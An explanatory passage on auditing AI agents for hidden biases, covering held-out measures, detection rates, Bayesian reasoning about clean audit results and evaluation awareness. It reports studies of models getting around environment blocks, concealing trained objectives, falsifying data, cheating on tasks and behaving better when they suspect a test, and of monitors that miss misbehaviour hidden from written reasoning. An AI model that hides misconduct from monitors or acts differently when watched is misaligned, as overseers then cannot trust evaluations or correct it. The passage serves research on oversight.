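A held-out measure loses its value if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the agent, all with a true bias of 4 on novel projects, and estimates each one's bias from 35 true answers. Each estimate is typically off by about 2. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be close to 0 on average, so the company would pick the version with that estimate and think it had removed the bias.

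OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests that OpenAI built after it had finished training the model. Each test starts just after something has blocked the model's work and measures how often the model tries to get around the block. When the block was a warning or restriction in the work environment, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a second AI model had refused permission, Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. These results are better evidence than a score on a training task, although OpenAI points out that a test without failures doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction.

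OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The drop is too large to be chance, but the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. Some of the drop could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The two tests that count what the models did are less affected by this problem.

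### Find out whether the test would have caught a bias

Finding no bias means little if the test would have missed it. For budgets, the company can calculate how often the test would catch a bias of a given size. Suppose the company calls the agent biased when the average difference over 35 true answers is more than 4 in either direction. The test would then catch a bias of 8 about 98% of the time, a bias of 4 half the time and a bias of 2 only 17% of the time.

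No such formula exists for a team that questions a model and reads its transcripts. Researchers instead plant a known bias and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. This is like planting a case with a known answer, except that the researchers know the expert's bias instead. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found it. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others also had access to its weights and training data.

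Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the exercise in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, which Shenoy and colleagues later used to test their introspection adapter. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as deferring to users who are wrong, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess to it, using either a milder or a stronger form of training. The AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

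| Investigation | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. For the hardest group of models, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

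The detection rate also depended heavily on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of Petri's simulated conversations, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and deference in 41. The summaries helped it find deference but distracted it from questions it would otherwise have asked.

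One planted behaviour resembles a bias that appears only in hard cases. The model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that had been trained less strongly against confessing.

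The company also needs to know how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model. The benchmark doesn't show this, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included innocent models in a much smaller test. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but an audit that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

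The company could plant a bias too. It could train some copies of its agent to add 20 to novel budgets, mix them with unchanged copies and give them all to investigators. The unchanged copies would still have the agent's original bias, so an investigator who flagged one as biased might be right.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its training hid the bias instead of removing it. It runs an audit that catches a share t of hidden biases and wrongly flags a share u of unbiased agents. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a hidden bias:

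0.3 × (1 − t) / [0.3 × (1 − t) + 0.7 × (1 − u)].

With t = 60% and no false alarms, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. Among 100 companies in the same position, 30 would have a hidden bias, and the audit would catch 18. The other 12 would get a clean result, along with the 70 companies that have no bias, so 12 of the 82 clean results would be wrong.

False alarms matter more when the audit flags an agent than when it finds nothing. If the audit also flags 20% of unbiased agents, a clean result leaves an 18% chance of a hidden bias, and an alarm raises the chance only to 56%.

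| Share of hidden biases the audit catches | Chance of a hidden bias after a clean result (no false alarms) |
|---|---|
| 22% | 25% |
| 36% | 22% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 87% | 5% |

The rates in the table are close to AuditBench's figures for the hardest models, ordinary chat, the best tool, and the best tool on the easiest models. The company doesn't know which row applies to its own agent.

If each run of the audit has an independent 60% chance of catching the bias, a second clean result reduces the chance that the bias remains from 15% to about 6%. But if the audit always catches some kinds of bias and never catches others, the chance stays at 15%. The animal welfare and deference results suggest that real audits are between these two cases, so a different kind of audit is usually a better use of money than a repeat.

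A bias that arose naturally in training may also be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour with narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas an ordinary bias may be spread more widely. Researchers also choose behaviours to plant that they can describe and confirm, and investigators know there is something to find. The adapters that made models describe their own tendencies likewise did worse on tendencies that were there from the start. If the audit detects 60% of planted biases but only 30% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the 30% chance of a hidden bias only to 23%.

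However, the AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviours. An agent that sincerely budgets too high has no reason to deny its habits, so it might describe them freely if asked the right question.

### When the expert can tell a test from real work

All of this assumes that the expert behaves the same way in the test as at work. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

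*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, shows how a model's awareness of being tested complicates the evidence from training. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to vary this awareness, covert actions became rarer with more awareness and more common with less. The study therefore couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the fall.

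Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, who also worked on that study, write that awareness has already influenced the results of tests on current models. The newest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, show it rising:

| Model and setting | What counts as awareness | Share of runs | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
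| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | The reasoning mentions a test | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's deception tests | The reasoning mentions a test | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal signals link awareness to a choice | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

The rows use different methods, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in cheema's LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning probably underestimates its awareness, because Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 didn't always put its awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the internal activity of any of the six open models studied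 could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance, though imperfectly.

When Apollo tested Astra in a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for the work.

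cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects Mythos 5.2's choices but not in which direction or by how much. The direction isn't obvious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' scores on the test about respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested far more often there, but what mattered was what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of runs when they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The matching of tests to real sessions was only approximate.

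The paired test offers a way to measure the effect of awareness. A tester can give a model the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on two successive Anthropic models, using a single task that offered a tempting way to cheat:

| Runs in which the model cheated | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
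|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| Task described as a benchmark of agent behaviour | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Telling the models about the test doubled the apparent improvement. A developer who compared the two models on a test they could recognise would measure changes in behaviour and awareness together. peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose the wording because it had produced the most revealing change in earlier work.

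Even the 34% may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the statement. If it did in half of them, and suspicion had the same effect as the statement, the cheating rate in the other half would be about 61%. Telling a model that the work is real doesn't remove the suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested.

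Developers can make their tests more realistic, and OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in actual use. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the task itself can give a model clues that it is being tested. Developers probably don't yet give models many of the dangerous tasks they want to test, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however good the simulation is. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a held-out measure can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it.

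The budget company can avoid much of this problem by checking real work. It can let the agent set its budgets as usual, then choose 35 novel projects at random and buy the true answers. The agent cannot detect the audit from the files, because the company chooses the projects only after the agent has done the work. If the agent still has a bias of 8, the company will have overspent by about $280,000 on those projects before finding out, which not every principal would accept.

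Random checks work badly for rare, serious failures. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them. A random sample of 35 tasks would contain no such case about 98% of the time.
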